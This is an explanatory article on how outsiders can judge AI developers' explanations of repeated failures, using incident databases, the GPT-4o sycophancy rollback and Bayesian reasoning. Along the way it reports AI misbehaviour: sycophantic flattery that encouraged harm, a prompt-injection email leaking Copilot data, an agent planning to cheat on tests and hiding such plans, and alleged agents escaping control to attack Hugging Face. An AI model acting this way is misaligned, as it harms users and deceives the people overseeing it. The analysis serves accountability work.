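# Repeated AI safety failures: judging a developer's explanations and deciding when to escalate

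## What does a developer owe after an AI failure, and what do developers usually do?

When an AI system fails, the company that built it usually gives the first account of what went wrong. The company has the logs, test results and history of changes, while outsiders see little more than the output that caused the problem. Its account may be a blog post, a social media message or a spokesperson's answer to a journalist. Since about 2018, volunteers and researchers have collected reports of these failures in public databases, and other researchers have used them to tally how companies respond.

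An early case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, Tay was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a corporate vice president then published a blog post that described the testing before launch and promised to "iterate" on the technology. The offensive messages came back. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) records several attempts to repair Tay, repeated failures, and Microsoft's decision to shut it down permanently. xAI's chatbot Grok has since gone through a longer run of failures and explanations.

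An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its developer or operator allowed. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A deployed model is one available to customers or the public, as Tay was. Undeployed models, which are still in training, testing or internal use, can also cause incidents.

Different texts define these words differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether to include harm that almost happened. The editors of the AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, include it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only harm that has occurred, as does the EU AI Act in its definition of a "serious incident". California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers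 some events in which nobody is injured, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If a record of a company's failures leaves out near misses, readers can't use it to find a pattern among them.

A failure can have both an immediate cause and a root cause. Suppose an employee edits the standing instructions of a public chatbot, and the chatbot starts to insult people. The edit is the immediate cause, the last event that produced the failure. The root cause is the technical or organisational condition that let one unreviewed edit reach the public. Reversing the edit ends the incident but leaves that condition in place. A corrective action is a change that the developer makes or promises to prevent the failure from happening again. In this case, requiring a second person to approve every edit would be a corrective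 action aimed at the root cause.

### Explaining and being held to account

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but the definition also fits private companies fairly well. The actor can be an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a regulator, an auditor or a journalist.

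He described three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, after a failure, offers explanations and justifications. Then the forum questions the actor and may doubt both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, often with a sanction. Scholars had disagreed over whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens argued that it should, because the possibility of a sanction, even if no one ever imposes it, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He chose the milder word "consequences" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot punish anyone, may still obtain redress for people. Consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and a body other than the forum may impose them.

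By this standard, a company blog post completes at most the first stage. It gives an explanation, but the company chooses what to include, addresses the public rather than a particular forum, and doesn't have to answer follow-up questions. Bovens called this kind of account-giving "a monologue without engagement" and did not count it as accountability. He excluded transparency for a similar reason: publishing information helps a forum do its work but doesn't guarantee that any forum will look at it. A post can still start a real accountability process if a regulator, a court or a persistent reporter takes it up and has some means of pressing the company.

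After an incident, engineering teams often hold a blameless postmortem, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes as a thorough investigation that looks for failures without punishing the people involved. This approach is sensible because staff who fear punishment hide things, which makes root causes harder to find. The paper also recommends that AI companies revise their safety policies based on what they find. A postmortem is easy to confuse with accountability, but it is an internal exercise, and a promise not to blame individual engineers gives outsiders no reason to excuse the company.

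So many people contribute to decisions in a large organisation that outsiders can seldom work out who did what, which Bovens discusses as the problem of "many hands". One solution, often used by courts and administrative bodies, is to treat the organisation itself as the actor and hold it answerable for the collective result. If a developer traces a failure to one employee's mistake, a forum can accept that this may be the immediate cause and still ask the company why one person's mistake was enough to cause the failure.

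The law so far demands less than this. Sidhu and colleagues explain that under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU AI Act provides for serious incidents to be reported to authorities, but not to the public. Under the European Commission's draft reporting template, the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the definitive root cause can wait for the final report. That seems a fair standard for public explanations too. Nobody can demand a root cause on the first day, but a company that has given only the immediate cause still owes the public an explanation of the root cause.

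### Three kinds of repetition

A second failure can resemble the first in quite different respects, and the differences affect what it implies about the company.

The same harmful output may appear again. Chatbots have repeatedly invented legal cases, and *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) lists fines for American lawyers who filed them, including a total of $5,000 for two lawyers over six false citations and $31,000 for a California firm. Repetition of this kind is weak evidence about any one developer, because the cases may involve different products and a system with millions of users will produce some bad outputs even if its makers are careful.

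The same root cause may also produce a second failure, which can look different from the first. In the example of the edited chatbot, another unreviewed edit six months later might make it give false medical advice. The two failures would look unrelated to the public, but someone who knew how edits were released would see that the company had left the same defect in place. An unfixed defect is more damaging to the company than two unrelated failures, although the company may not have understood the root cause the first time and may never have claimed to fix it.

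A promised fix may fail. Tay's makers tried several times to stop its offensive messages, but the messages continued. YouTube's app for children may be another example. A newspaper reported that the app was "STILL showing disturbing videos" and, in the same article, listed the channels YouTube had removed and the rules it had tightened.

The third kind bears most directly on credibility because it can turn out to be false. The company has examined its own system, with better access than anyone else, and told the public that a particular change will prevent a repeat. If the failure recurs, the company misdiagnosed the problem, did not carry out the change, made a change that was too weak, or promised more than it had reason to. Only some of these involve bad faith, since engineers often misdiagnose complicated systems, but each gives an outsider a reason to believe the next assurance somewhat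 less. A company that promises only to learn and improve can never break its word, so a vague promise deserves less credit from the start than a specific one.

### How often companies respond, and to whom

The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation, where accident investigators publish detailed findings and the whole industry learns from them. But the database depends on press reports, which rarely contain enough technical detail for an engineer to learn from. So at the start of 2023, its editors began tagging official responses from the companies involved. To count, a response must at least acknowledge the incident openly and directly. It may also explain what happened, why, and what the company is doing to prevent a repeat.

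Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. They sorted all the incidents by who had built the system, who had deployed it and whom it had harmed. They then read the 48 incidents that had a tagged response, which included 163 tagged reports. Since the tagging began, only 5.8% of new incidents had received a response.

Even that figure is too high, because Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged reports did not fit the database's own definition. Many recorded the reactions of other people, such as victims, parents and legislators. Others contained a remark that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company, often one that shifted the blame. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented authors, said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. A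 developer of software for predicting sepsis responded to reports of high error rates by saying that hospitals could adjust the model themselves. Only five of the 163 reports were official responses in the full sense. (One passage of the paper gives the total as 64, but 163 fits its other figures.) The five included the post about Tay, a security company's "Field Incident Report" after its robot had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini chatbot. By Richards and colleagues' reading, all five expressed an intention to improve, but none told the public what the company had learnt or would do differently.

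Companies seem to respond less often to failures of systems they both built and ran, even though they have nobody else to blame. Incidents with a single organisation in both roles make up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Large technology companies dominate this group, and the people harmed are usually their users. Of seven such incidents with harmed users and a tagged response, public authorities forced the response in three, using existing consumer or data law. In most of the others, the company issued a statement acknowledging the incident or temporarily switched off a feature.

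Organisations seem to get a better response from developers than individuals do. After Tay harmed users, Microsoft wrote a blog post. When a different Microsoft product harmed an organisation, the company opened an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues call their evidence tentative, and a contrast that rests so heavily on two incidents at one company cannot establish a rule. It is consistent with Bovens's point about consequences, since an organisation with lawyers and a business relationship can impose consequences that a scattered group of users mostly cannot.

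The same researchers picked out six types of incident that come up again and again:

- social media platforms steering users to false or harmful content;
- crashes of Tesla cars, with 41 incidents;
- language models that other businesses have built into their own products;
- government uses of AI, especially by the police;
- anonymous deepfakes, meaning fabricated images, audio or video of real people, on social media;
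- scams, nearly all of them using deepfakes, with 44 incidents.

When failures involved language models in other firms' products, they found no response from any large technology company. Deepfakes drew the loudest public reaction, perhaps because nobody could identify a responsible party. Among the Tesla crashes, collisions with emergency vehicles stood out. When a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked police car in California, reporters noted that it was the third such collision and, because of the repetition, turned their criticism from the driver to the company. Press reports could not establish whether the three crashes shared a root cause.

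### Statements and what follows them

Xiao and colleagues used a different collection, the AIAAIC Repository, which is maintained by volunteers and also draws mainly on the press. They read 200 incidents closely and identified ten kinds of action that people or organisations take after harm. They grouped these under four goals, which are to make the harm visible (acknowledgment), to assign responsibility through investigations and lawsuits (attribution), to punish those responsible or compensate those harmed (remedy), and to change a product, a policy or the law (reform). They then looked for these actions in all 1,060 complete incidents submitted before December 2024.

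Acknowledgment appeared in 54% of incidents and attribution in 47%, compared with 28% for reform and 15% for remedy. These figures count actions by anyone, including regulators, courts, journalists and users. The individual actions are therefore more useful for understanding company conduct.

| Action after the incident | By anyone | By an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 51% | 46% |
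| Investigation | 34% | 7% |
| Lawsuit | 17% | 1% |
| Content removal or product recall | 11% | 9% |
| Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or other penalty | 11% | 1% |
| Change to the system's design | 11% | 10% |
| Public outcry | 9% | 0% |
| New law or policy | 7% | 3% |
| Compensation | 6% | 5% |
| Discontinuation of the product or feature | 4% | 4% |

AI companies (here, firms that develop, deploy or sell AI) made statements in 489 incidents, changed a system's design in 109, and investigated in 72. Outsiders do not always learn what these investigations find. For example, the software company Figma reviewed an AI feature suspected of copying existing designs but never fully disclosed its findings. Regulators did most of the investigating and imposed nearly all the penalties.

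"Acknowledgment" is defined broadly here, to include public outcry and any statement by the responsible party, even a denial. Tesla's release of vehicle logs that suggested driver error after one crash counts as communication, as does Air Canada's admission that its chatbot had misinformed a customer. This breadth probably accounts for most of the difference between the 51% here and the 5.8% in the AI Incident Database, whose editors were looking for official responses. Companies often say something about a failure but seldom volunteer their own account of it. Popchanovska and colleagues, who extracted the reported countermeasures from 9,705 news articles, found so many refusals of responsibility that they gave "Avoidance & Denial" its own category. They also had to add a category for investigating incidents, because their starting list, drawn from 13 published frameworks, had a heading for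 responding to incidents but none for finding out why they happened.

Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to code the 1,060 incidents from their summaries and linked articles. The model first extracted who had done what, then recorded whether each of the ten actions was present and who had taken it, with supporting evidence from the text. To check the results, three people coded a sample of 200 incidents, with 20 for each action, half with the action and half without. The model's coding matched theirs for 87% of the actions and 79% of the actors. For investigations, compensation and design changes, the agreement was 80%.

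A sample split evenly across categories makes the model's labels for rare categories look more accurate than they are. If the model had wrongly labeled 3% of the roughly 1,000 incidents without compensation as having it, about 30 of its 65 compensation cases would be false. If it tended to miss compensation, the true number would be higher than 65. The 4% and 6% figures are therefore rough, but errors of this size are much too small to explain the gap between them and the 51% for statements.

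Relying on the press distorts the counts in more than one direction. Reporters favour surprising and controversial failures, so less striking ones go uncounted. Press reports also miss remedies that companies never announce, such as private settlements or internal changes, and Xiao and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated remedy for this reason. News coverage often ends before lawsuits do. In the AI Incident Database, a handful of people, several of them editors, submitted hundreds of reports each, almost all in English, so the number of entries on a subject partly reflects what those people chose to look for. Percentages from either collection describe reported incidents, and nobody knows how closely these resemble unreported ones.

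Company filings offer a check that does not depend on journalists. Firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, and they face liability for misstatements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings from before and after each one. The company reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%, and in another 23 it rewrote its description of the risk to refer to the incident. Part of the reason is that the legal test is whether information would matter to a reasonable investor, and one bad chatbot answer may not matter for a company the size of Alphabet. The sample also leaves out private firms such as OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. When companies did change course, as when the robotaxi firm Cruise recalled the software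 of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the change to regulators, courts or the press, not to disclosure.

Neither Richards and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues tried to establish whether the explanations were true. They could not have done so from their material, because a newspaper article that quotes a company's account of a fault seldom includes enough information to check it. Nor did they follow companies over time to see whether the failures recurred. A design change counts as reform when the press reports it, even if the new design fails a month later, because the later failure may enter the collection as a separate incident with no link to the company's earlier promise. Sidhu and colleagues list whether to count repeat occurrences of a failure as one incident or several as an unsolved problem. For now, anyone who wants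 to know whether a company's fixes have held has to compare its promises with its later failures by hand.

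## How can an outsider test a developer's explanation?

It can take months to learn whether a company's fix has held, but users, journalists and regulators often have to decide what to make of an explanation on the day it appears. They can ask six questions about it:

1. Has the company named a mechanism specific enough to be wrong?
2. Does that mechanism fit the timing and spread of the failure?
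3. Has the company explained why its existing safeguards did not work, including any it promised after an earlier failure?
4. Did the company disclose the problem before outsiders found it?
5. Can anyone outside the company inspect the records behind the explanation?
6. Does the corrective action follow from the cause, and has anyone retested it?

The list is this reference's own synthesis, and no regulator uses it in this form. Much of it comes from the US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which helps prosecutors judge a company's internal rules and checks after misconduct. Prosecutors ask what root-cause analysis the company did, who did it and which controls failed. They also ask whether the company had earlier chances to detect the problem, why it missed them, and what specific changes it has made in response. The same questions appear in the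 previous edition (Department of Justice, 2023). The 2024 edition added questions about AI, such as how quickly a company can detect and correct bad decisions by its AI systems.

In December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence". Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the nine-page memo tells companies to keep rigorous internal controls and to find and fix problems quickly, but that the department does not intend to become a "general regulator" of AI. All of this guidance concerns crimes, but most AI failures are not crimes, and a newspaper reader cannot compel answers as prosecutors can. The questions about causes and missed warnings are still useful, because organisations miss warnings in much the same way whether or not a crime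 results.

On the technical side, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. Agents are AI systems that act through tools such as web browsers, but much of the scheme also suits chatbots. System factors are features of how the developer built the AI, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors are features of the situation, such as an unclear task or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in how the agent handled its task, and the term doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

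Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. The agent made a cognitive error when it treated the page's text as a command. The page was a contextual factor, and the lack of a filter on the agent's input was a system factor. Cognitive errors arise from contextual and system factors, so a company that says only that its model "misunderstood" has given the immediate cause but not the factors that led to it.

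### Two accounts of one bad update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it agreed with and flattered users far too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, which it supplied. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

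OpenAI explained itself twice within the week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It did not mention the results of its pre-launch tests. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, called this post "relatively thin". The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on May 2 and was much longer. Willison compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

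### A mechanism that could be wrong

The explanation "too much short-term feedback" is hard to refute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much feedback it used or how much would have been right. The second explanation is more specific. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

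This explanation is plausible, since earlier research that Ezell and colleagues cite suggests that users may reward agreeable answers even when they are incorrect. It is also testable. If OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs signal and the new model was just as sycophantic, the signal would not be the main cause.

OpenAI did not report running that experiment. It called its findings an "early assessment" and said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. This caution is to the company's credit, but it makes the explanation harder to disprove, because almost any result would fit some combination of the changes.

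The timing partly supports OpenAI's explanation, since the behaviour came with the update and the company withdrew the update to end it. But a rollback removes every change at once, so it cannot show which one was responsible. Outsiders might have learned more from which users were affected. If ChatGPT's memory of past conversations were the main cause, people who had switched memory off should have seen much less flattery. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no figures on this.

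Outsiders can sometimes test an explanation by checking whether the failure still occurs without its supposed cause. For example, a developer may blame a faulty system prompt, the standing instructions it attaches to every conversation in its own app. Programmers who connect to the model directly may get it without those instructions. If they then see the same failure, the developer's explanation is wrong or incomplete.

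### Why the safeguards did not work

Engineers use fault-tree analysis to work out which combinations of events can produce a failure. They put the failure at the top and ask what must happen for it to occur. Where several events must all happen, they join them with an AND gate. Where any one is enough, they use an OR gate. A small tree for a chatbot might look like this:

- Harmful answers reach many users. This requires all three of the following (AND):
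  - someone makes a bad change, which could be an employee's unauthorised edit, a flawed reward signal or an outsider's tampering (OR);
  - the review before release misses it;
  - monitoring after release does not catch it in time.

Suppose one release in 20 contains a bad change, reviewers miss one bad change in five, and monitoring misses one in ten. If the checks fail independently, one release in 1,000 causes harm (1/20 × 1/5 × 1/10).

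"An employee did it" explains only the first branch, the change itself. The "unauthorized modification" that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in May 2025 was such a change. The review and monitoring branches matter more for the future, because somebody will eventually make another bad change.

The multiplication also requires independent checks. If monitoring relies on the same measurements as the review, it will miss whatever the review missed, and the rate in this example rises to one release in 100. OpenAI's training and testing may have shared this weakness. Thumbs ratings helped train the updated model and were also used to evaluate it in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version before everyone gets it. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests lacked the right signals for sycophancy,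 though it did not explicitly make this connection.

The most useful part of the second account covers the review. OpenAI disclosed that its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The standard tests of the model's behaviour and the A/B test looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

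None of that was in the first post. Someone who had read only that post would have thought OpenAI made a mistake in training. The second post revealed that the company had also received a warning and overruled it, which is what a prosecutor's question about missed opportunities is meant to uncover.

OpenAI said less about monitoring. The update reached all users within about a day, and the company took two more days to recognise the problem. A slower release might have limited the damage. The opt-in "alpha" test that OpenAI promised for some launches would offer some of the same protection.

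Accident researchers have long warned investigators not to stop at the last human error. Aviation investigators use a classification that runs from the unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components interact in ways nobody planned for. A fault tree that includes only broken parts would miss these accidents. Investigators who follow her method map who was supposed to control what, what information those people had, and why their decisions seemed reasonable to them. The GPT-4o update fits Leveson's account fairly well, since OpenAI had judged each change separately and the trouble seems to have come from the combination.

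The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower failure in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and NASA and its contractor gradually accepted the damage as a normal risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. They did not think they were breaking rules, because their idea of what was acceptable had shifted as evidence of damage built up.

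An AI company could drift in the same way if it kept launching models over its testers' objections and saw no obvious harm. One overruled warning can't establish that this happened at OpenAI. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and an outsider would need to know how often testers had objected to the others and how managers responded. OpenAI did not disclose this. Neither of its posts mentioned an earlier promise about sycophancy, so it had no previous fix to account for. The second post, published on May 2, made several specific promises that OpenAI would need to account for in any later explanation.

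### Who found the problem, and who can check the account

A company that reports a failure before anyone else has noticed shows that its monitoring works, and it has less opportunity to fit its story to what outsiders already know. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to treat a company's own detection of misconduct as a strong sign that its compliance programme was working. Under the department's March 2026 enforcement policy, a disclosure counts as voluntary only if it comes before the department knows of the misconduct and before exposure is imminent, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026).

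OpenAI does poorly on this question. Users complained about the flattery before the company withdrew the update. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It said it had watched internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, but outsiders cannot tell which revealed the problem first.

But late discovery is weak evidence of carelessness. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. OpenAI also volunteered that testers had warned it, which made its decision look worse. A company has little reason to invent that, so this part of its account is more credible than the parts that make it look good.

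Its records could settle much of the rest. Ezell and colleagues list three kinds that an investigator may need:

- activity logs, which contain the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and the times of each;
- system documentation, including a log of changes for every new version and, in serious cases, access to the model itself;
- information about tools, such as which ones an agent used, what it did with them and what errors occurred.

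Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, such as the approval process and the company's documented safeguards. For the GPT-4o update, the relevant records would include the weights of the reward signals, the A/B test results, the testers' notes and any notes managers made on the decision to launch. OpenAI's post contained none of these, so outsiders could not verify how strongly the testers objected, how much the new signal changed the training, or whether the thumbs ratings mattered more than memory.

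The same problem arises with security flaws. In 2025, researchers reported that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories described what had happened, but Ezell and colleagues couldn't determine from the public information exactly why the assistant had followed the instructions. They wrote that to judge whether the patch was adequate, investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and the record of changes to its defences.

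Companies may also delete records before anyone asks for them. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an incident needs further investigation. Investigators may also want to reproduce a failure, which requires the same version of the model, so a developer that rolls back an update should keep a copy of the version it withdrew.

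### A repair that matches the cause

In its first account, OpenAI proposed some fixes that followed from the cause it gave, such as giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Other fixes did not follow from that cause, such as offering a choice of personalities for ChatGPT, which might please users but would not stop another bad update from passing review.

The second account matched fixes to failures more closely. OpenAI said it was adding a test for sycophancy, which the launch process had lacked. Because managers had overruled the testers, it also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the numbers looked good. The match was weakest on training, because OpenAI did not say how it would prevent a new reward signal from weakening the main one again. Nearly all of its list dealt with review and communication.

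OpenAI reported no retest of any of these measures, which is unsurprising a week after the failure. Prosecutors also ask companies about retests, which they call control testing. For a good retest, OpenAI could run its new sycophancy tests on the version it had withdrawn. If that version passed, the tests would be no use for catching this kind of failure. If it failed, OpenAI could run them on the next release and publish both scores.

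Users can test a new model for flattery without the company's help. The promise to block launches is much harder to check, because the public seldom learns that the company blocked a launch or that a tester objected to one that went ahead.

### Why the chatbot's own account is not evidence

A chatbot's explanation of its own misbehavior is not evidence about the cause, even if it is fluent. A language model generates text that plausibly continues the conversation. It cannot consult the company's change logs, reward settings or internal messages unless someone has supplied them. Its answer may reflect news reports about the incident or a hint in the question. A sycophantic model's answer is especially unreliable because the model tends to confirm whatever theory the user suggests.

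A model's explanation of how it reached even a single answer is unreliable. Ezell and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" on new questions, but their written explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

The reasoning a model writes while it works is more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping software tests, and investigators could compare that plan with what it did. They still need to be cautious, because training that penalises a model for writing such plans can lead it to hide them. If a chatbot recites what appears to be a suspicious line from its system prompt, investigators can check the company's change log to see whether the line is real or invented.

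### Security and legal risk

Companies have two respectable reasons to withhold details. A full explanation may show attackers how to repeat an exploit and may give evidence to people who want to sue.

Ezell and colleagues separate what a developer reports from what it keeps for investigators. Reports can use redacted logs and leave out users' personal information, while investigators get fuller records and, if the incident is serious enough, access to the model under secure conditions. The developer can usually tell the public when the failure began and ended, which version was involved, what kind of change caused it, which checks missed it, who reported it first and how the repair was tested, without publishing a working attack, source code or anyone's messages. OpenAI described a reward signal, a timeline and a missing test without revealing any obvious security secret. The security argument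 for withholding details is weak when, as in OpenAI's case, the failure involved no attacker.

Legal liability is the harder problem, because a sentence admitting that testers had raised concerns would help a plaintiff. Under its March 2026 enforcement policy, the Department of Justice will decline to prosecute a company that discloses misconduct voluntarily, cooperates fully and makes timely repairs, including a root-cause analysis. Aggravating circumstances, such as repeat misconduct within five years, can rule this out. But the policy rewards disclosure to prosecutors, not to the public, and it offers no protection from private lawsuits. American federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of negligence, but that rule does not necessarily cover a company's written analysis of what went wrong. Lawyers therefore have a reason to let a company announce a fix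 but not explain the failure.

A company can give dates, versions and test results without conceding that it broke the law. If it withholds other details, it can say what it is withholding, why, and whether any regulator or outside investigator has seen it. Readers should treat the missing part as unknown. A legal reason for silence neither proves that the company is hiding something nor makes the rest of its explanation more credible.

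## How much should repetition count against a developer?

When a company's system fails again, outsiders also learn something about the earlier failure. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in March, the company blames a one-off mistake, and the chatbot gives similar advice in September. The two failures may have separate causes, or they may share a cause that the company never corrected.

### Updating after each failure

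Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability of one hypothesis with the probability of its rival. If the chance of a shared cause is 0.2 and the chance of isolated causes is 0.8, the odds on a shared cause are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the cause is shared ÷ chance of the evidence if the causes are isolated)

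The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however alarming the evidence is.

In an invented example, an observer thinks after a first failure that there is a 0.2 chance that the company has left a root cause in place. The chance of another failure within a year is 0.6 if it has, and 0.1 if the first failure was isolated. A recurrence is therefore six times as likely if a root cause remains, so each one multiplies the odds of that by 6, from 0.25 to 1.5, then 9, then 54. Probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one, so odds of 1.5 give 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.60.

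Now suppose the product has far more users and more people are looking for failures. The chance of another reported failure is 0.4 if the causes are isolated and 0.8 if they are shared, so each recurrence now only doubles the odds that the causes are shared.

| Recurrences so far | Probability of a shared cause: light use, little monitoring | Probability of a shared cause: heavy use, close monitoring |
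|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Two | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Three | 0.98 | 0.67 |

After three recurrences, a shared cause is almost certain for the little-used product but only about twice as likely as not for the popular one. With enough users, even a well-run product will probably fail again within a year, so another failure is weaker evidence that the company is careless rather than unlucky.

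A year without a reported failure is also evidence about the developer, but it is weak evidence unless a failure would probably have been reported. For the popular product, such a year lowers the probability of a shared cause from 0.20 to about 0.08. But if hardly anyone is looking for failures, so that the chance of a reported failure is 0.06 with a shared cause and 0.01 without one, it lowers the probability only to 0.19.

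People will disagree about the starting figure. A more trusting observer might start at 0.05 and, using the ratio of 6, reach 0.24, 0.65 and 0.92 after one, two and three recurrences. The starting figure makes a large difference after one recurrence but a much smaller one after three.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each failure is a separate piece of evidence. If one bad update causes two failures in the same week, they should count as one. The ratio should also depend on what recurred. It is close to 1 for another invented legal citation, and higher for a failure the company had specifically promised to prevent.

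### What a raw count leaves out

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on four quantities:

reported incidents = amount of use × failures per unit of use × share detected × share disclosed

Only the rate of failures per unit of use measures how safe a system is. Suppose two companies' products get equal use. The first has 20 failures in a year, detects 80% of them and discloses every one it detects, so the public hears of 16. The second has 60 failures, detects a quarter of them and discloses a third of those, so the public hears of five. Judged by public reports, the first company looks about three times as bad as the second, even though it is safer and more open.

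Outsiders rarely know all four quantities, and the companies' own figures may not be comparable. Sidhu and colleagues find no standard way of deciding which alerts are real incidents or how severe they are, and no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. They also leave open how to count the harm when many products use the same model, so one faulty model inside 50 products could count as one incident or 50.

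A figure from California's lawsuit against OpenAI has these problems. The state sued in November 2026 over a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. But the attorney general's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard (2026).

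The count of 80 losses of control can't show whether OpenAI is better or worse than other developers. Eighty in a thousand test runs would be extraordinary, while 80 in ten million might mean that OpenAI was unusually good at noticing them. A rival that reports three may have had only three, or may have looked less carefully. But the count does make it hard to describe the Hugging Face attack as a freak event.

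The state and OpenAI disagree about how much credit the company deserves for openness. The state accuses it of stonewalling the investigation. OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organisations affected.

Observers should consider a developer's openness when they interpret the number of repeated failures, but openness does not excuse the problems those failures reveal. If a company discloses that the same missing check let its agents escape five times, its candour makes its account more believable, but the check is still missing. If observers punish every disclosure equally, companies will learn to look for failures less often and disclose fewer of them. Regulators face the same difficulty when they set penalties.

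### How people assign blame

Few people work out likelihood ratios when they read about a failure. The social psychologist Harold Kelley described what they do instead in *The processes of causal attribution* (1973). In his covariation model, people look for the cause that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. They use three kinds of information, which apply to a company as follows:

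- **Consistency:** has this company failed in this way before?
- **Distinctiveness:** is the failure confined to one product or situation, or does the company fail in others too?
- **Consensus:** do other companies fail in the same way?

People blame a company if it fails repeatedly, in several products, while its rivals do not, but they blame the type of system if every company fails repeatedly with only that type. This is reasonable as far as it goes, and it considers consensus (whether rivals fail too), which the Bayesian example left out. But Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* summarises research in which people put too much weight on character and use consensus less than the other two kinds of evidence, which are repetition and the range of systems that fail.

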